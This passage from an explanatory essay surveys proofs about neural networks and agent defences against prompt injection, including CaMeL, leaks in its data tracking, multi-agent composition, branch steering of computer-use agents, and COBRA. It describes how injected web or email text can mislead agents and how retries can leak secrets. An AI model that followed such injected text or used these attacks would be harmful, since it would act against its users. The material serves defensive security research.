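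This is an implementation gap, although no programmer made a mistake. To exploit it with a backdoor, an attacker has to supply the network and know a good deal about the computer it will run on. That could happen if a company downloads a network and accepts it because a verifier approved it. Rounding is a much smaller concern for a network that its owner trained honestly. Szász and colleagues don't have a practical verifier, but they expect one would need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed precision and order of operations. Jia and Rinard suggest using networks whose numbers are all multiples of a fixed step, which eliminates the rounding problem.

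Rounding had already undermined proofs in another field. Differential privacy protects the people in a database by adding random noise to published statistics. If the true count is 100, suitable noise makes any published number almost as likely as it would be if the count were 99, so the number reveals little about any one person. The proof assumes that the noise can be any real number. In 2012 Ilya Mironov pointed out that the usual way of generating noise on a computer can't produce every floating-point number. Some published values are therefore possible with a count of 100 but not with 99, and anyone who sees one can rule out 99.

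All four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable, even without tampering. Mironov proposed rounding the published result more coarsely and proved that this version is private under mild assumptions about the computer's arithmetic.

### What it costs to prove something about a network

A robustness certificate covers small changes to one input. Proving how well a network does its whole task takes much more computation. The obvious method is to run the network on every possible input. There are about 17 million inputs if each is a list of four whole numbers from 1 to 64. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

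In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten their proofs about transformers that pick the largest number in a list by using an explanation of how the network works. If researchers know that one part of the network gives more attention to larger numbers, they can check that part once instead of for every list. They turn the explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and computes an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations.

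The main obstacle is whatever the explanation leaves out. The weights may follow a simple pattern except for small, irregular differences. A proof has to allow for the case in which all these differences increase the error, and the allowances compound from one step to the next until the bound is too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the differences instead, but the result would no longer be a worst-case guarantee.

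Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proofs ran about three times faster than checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress in explaining networks, but checking every input would have been easy. The results are not evidence that such proofs are close to covering a large language model.

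### CaMeL

Other researchers treat the network as a black box and prove properties of the software around it. One use is defending against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and a language-model agent follows them as if they came from the user. Developers can train a model to resist this, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, limits what injected text can do even when it fools a model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document that he requested in a meeting:

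1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program finds Bob's address and the document's name in the meeting notes, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each action it checks these values against security policies. For example, it may ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

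The main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that the agent can follow only a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can change values in the plan and affect which of its branches the agent takes, but it can't add a step. This holds however easily untrusted text can manipulate the quarantined model, because the interpreter runs only the planned program.

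The policies are meant to stop an attacker from abusing the planned steps, for instance by changing Bob's address. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection, partly because someone has to write and maintain these policies. They also concede that it has side channels. An observer may learn something about private data from how often a program makes a harmless request, whether it stops with an error, or how long it takes. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose remedies borrowed from cryptography, such as making successful and failed steps take the same time.

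In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe two leaks in how CaMeL tracks private data. CaMeL labels a variable as private if a step that depends on private data changes it. If the private data causes the program to skip that step, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the private data. Computer scientists have known about leaks of this kind since the 1970s.

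The other leak comes from ordinary code outside the interpreter that starts a new run when one fails. Each run can reveal whether a policy blocked it. Over many runs, an attacker can combine these yes-or-no answers to recover a whole secret, as in a padding oracle attack. CaMeL censors error messages to limit the leak, but nobody has proved that this is enough.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that its programs don't leak secrets into public outputs, except possibly through whether a program finishes. The interpreter they verified is the one that runs the agent. As in verified cryptographic libraries, the proof covers only part of the system. It treats the language model as a source of random answers and excludes the code that contacts it.

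In simulated banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures occurred in a version that could declare some untrusted data trusted. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, this version completed 75% of the tasks. CaMeL completed 67% without its policies and 38% with them. With only 16 different tasks, the difference between 75% and 67% means little, but CaMeL's policies clearly reduced the number of tasks it completed.

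### Combining protected agents

CaMeL also assumes that the agent's instructions come from a trusted user. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent gives instructions to others. Each agent had CaMeL's protection, but text that one agent treated as untrusted data could become part of another agent's instructions, which that agent trusted. They proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such system that reads untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole. This usage gap resembles the failure of TLS proofs that covered one cipher suite at a time.

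In practice, protecting each agent separately still cut the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2% across five language models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that passing untrusted data between agents through a separate channel restores the guarantee, and in the test this reduced the share to zero. However, the attacks were not especially strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any added protection.

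### Branch steering

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for agents that use tools with clearly defined functions.

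The isolation worked as promised, so text on the screen could not add an action to the plan. But an attacker who controlled part of a web page could mislead the model that read the screen, so that the agent took a planned branch that suited the attacker, such as one that led to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but some attacks got past both.

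The tests left out CaMeL's security policies, so the results cover only isolation. A policy can be written to allow or block a command to send an email, but the position of a click on the screen doesn't reveal what the click will do.

Branch steering doesn't contradict CaMeL's guarantee, because control-flow integrity allows untrusted data to determine which planned branch runs. Cryptography's guessing game similarly doesn't cover leaks of message length, which Whisper Leak exploited.

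In October 2026, some of the same researchers proposed a remedy in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026). They built a benchmark of 101 tasks, on which attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against an isolated one. Before the agent sees any web page, their system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites it may contact. It then checks every outgoing web request and tool call against those limits. No attack on COBRA succeeded, and it completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the isolated agent.

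The team designed the benchmark around COBRA's own components, so COBRA's results on other people's benchmarks are more informative. Those benchmarks contained 1,312 attacks, and COBRA blocked all 1,259 that were of kinds it is meant to stop. To block some of them, it needed a description of the operations that a website offers. Without such descriptions, 14 of 19 attacks in one benchmark succeeded, all on websites that the agent was allowed to use.

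COBRA can't enforce a limit on a price that appears on the screen but not in the outgoing request. It also can't detect whether the text of a permitted comment is offensive, or whether a compromised server is doing something harmful with a valid request. Planning without seeing the screen also reduced performance on a general test of computer use, where the model Sonnet 5 completed 51% of tasks as an ordinary agent and 39% with COBRA.

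### Security games for AI systems

CaMeL and COBRA each make a fairly narrow guarantee about an agent's actions. In *Formal Guide to AIOracles*, Villa, Durak and colleagues (2026) want definitions that are modelled on those of cryptography and apply to AI systems in general. One of them, Tadayoshi Kohno, helped prove in 2002 that the repaired versions of SSH were secure.

An AIOracle consists of two procedures. LEARN turns data into a model, and INFER turns the model and a prompt into a result. A condition, φ, determines whether the result is acceptable. In the completeness game, φ should hold when nobody interferes. In the security game, it should still hold when an attacker has certain powers, such as seeing the model or influencing its training.

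φ can combine separate conditions for helpfulness and harmlessness. Villa and colleagues prove that designers can meet such conditions with separate modules and then combine them. They also prove that current ways of keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness, because a model that must hide what it learned can't always give a useful answer. They recommend keeping private data out of training, or letting only authorised people use a model trained on it.

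For agents, they propose that one AI system write a program and a second, more predictable one prove, before the program runs, that it obeys a set of rules. This is similar to Omohundro's proposal for dangerous situations. It works only if the first system writes code that the second can analyse.

The framework takes φ as given and includes no method for computing it. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for such general systems. If someone asks when their next meeting is, "after your current one" is correct but useless. A cryptographer can tell whether the attacker won the guessing game by comparing two bits, but people may disagree about whether the attacker won an AIOracle game. An engineer can check whether a running agent sends email outside the company, but not whether it is helpful.
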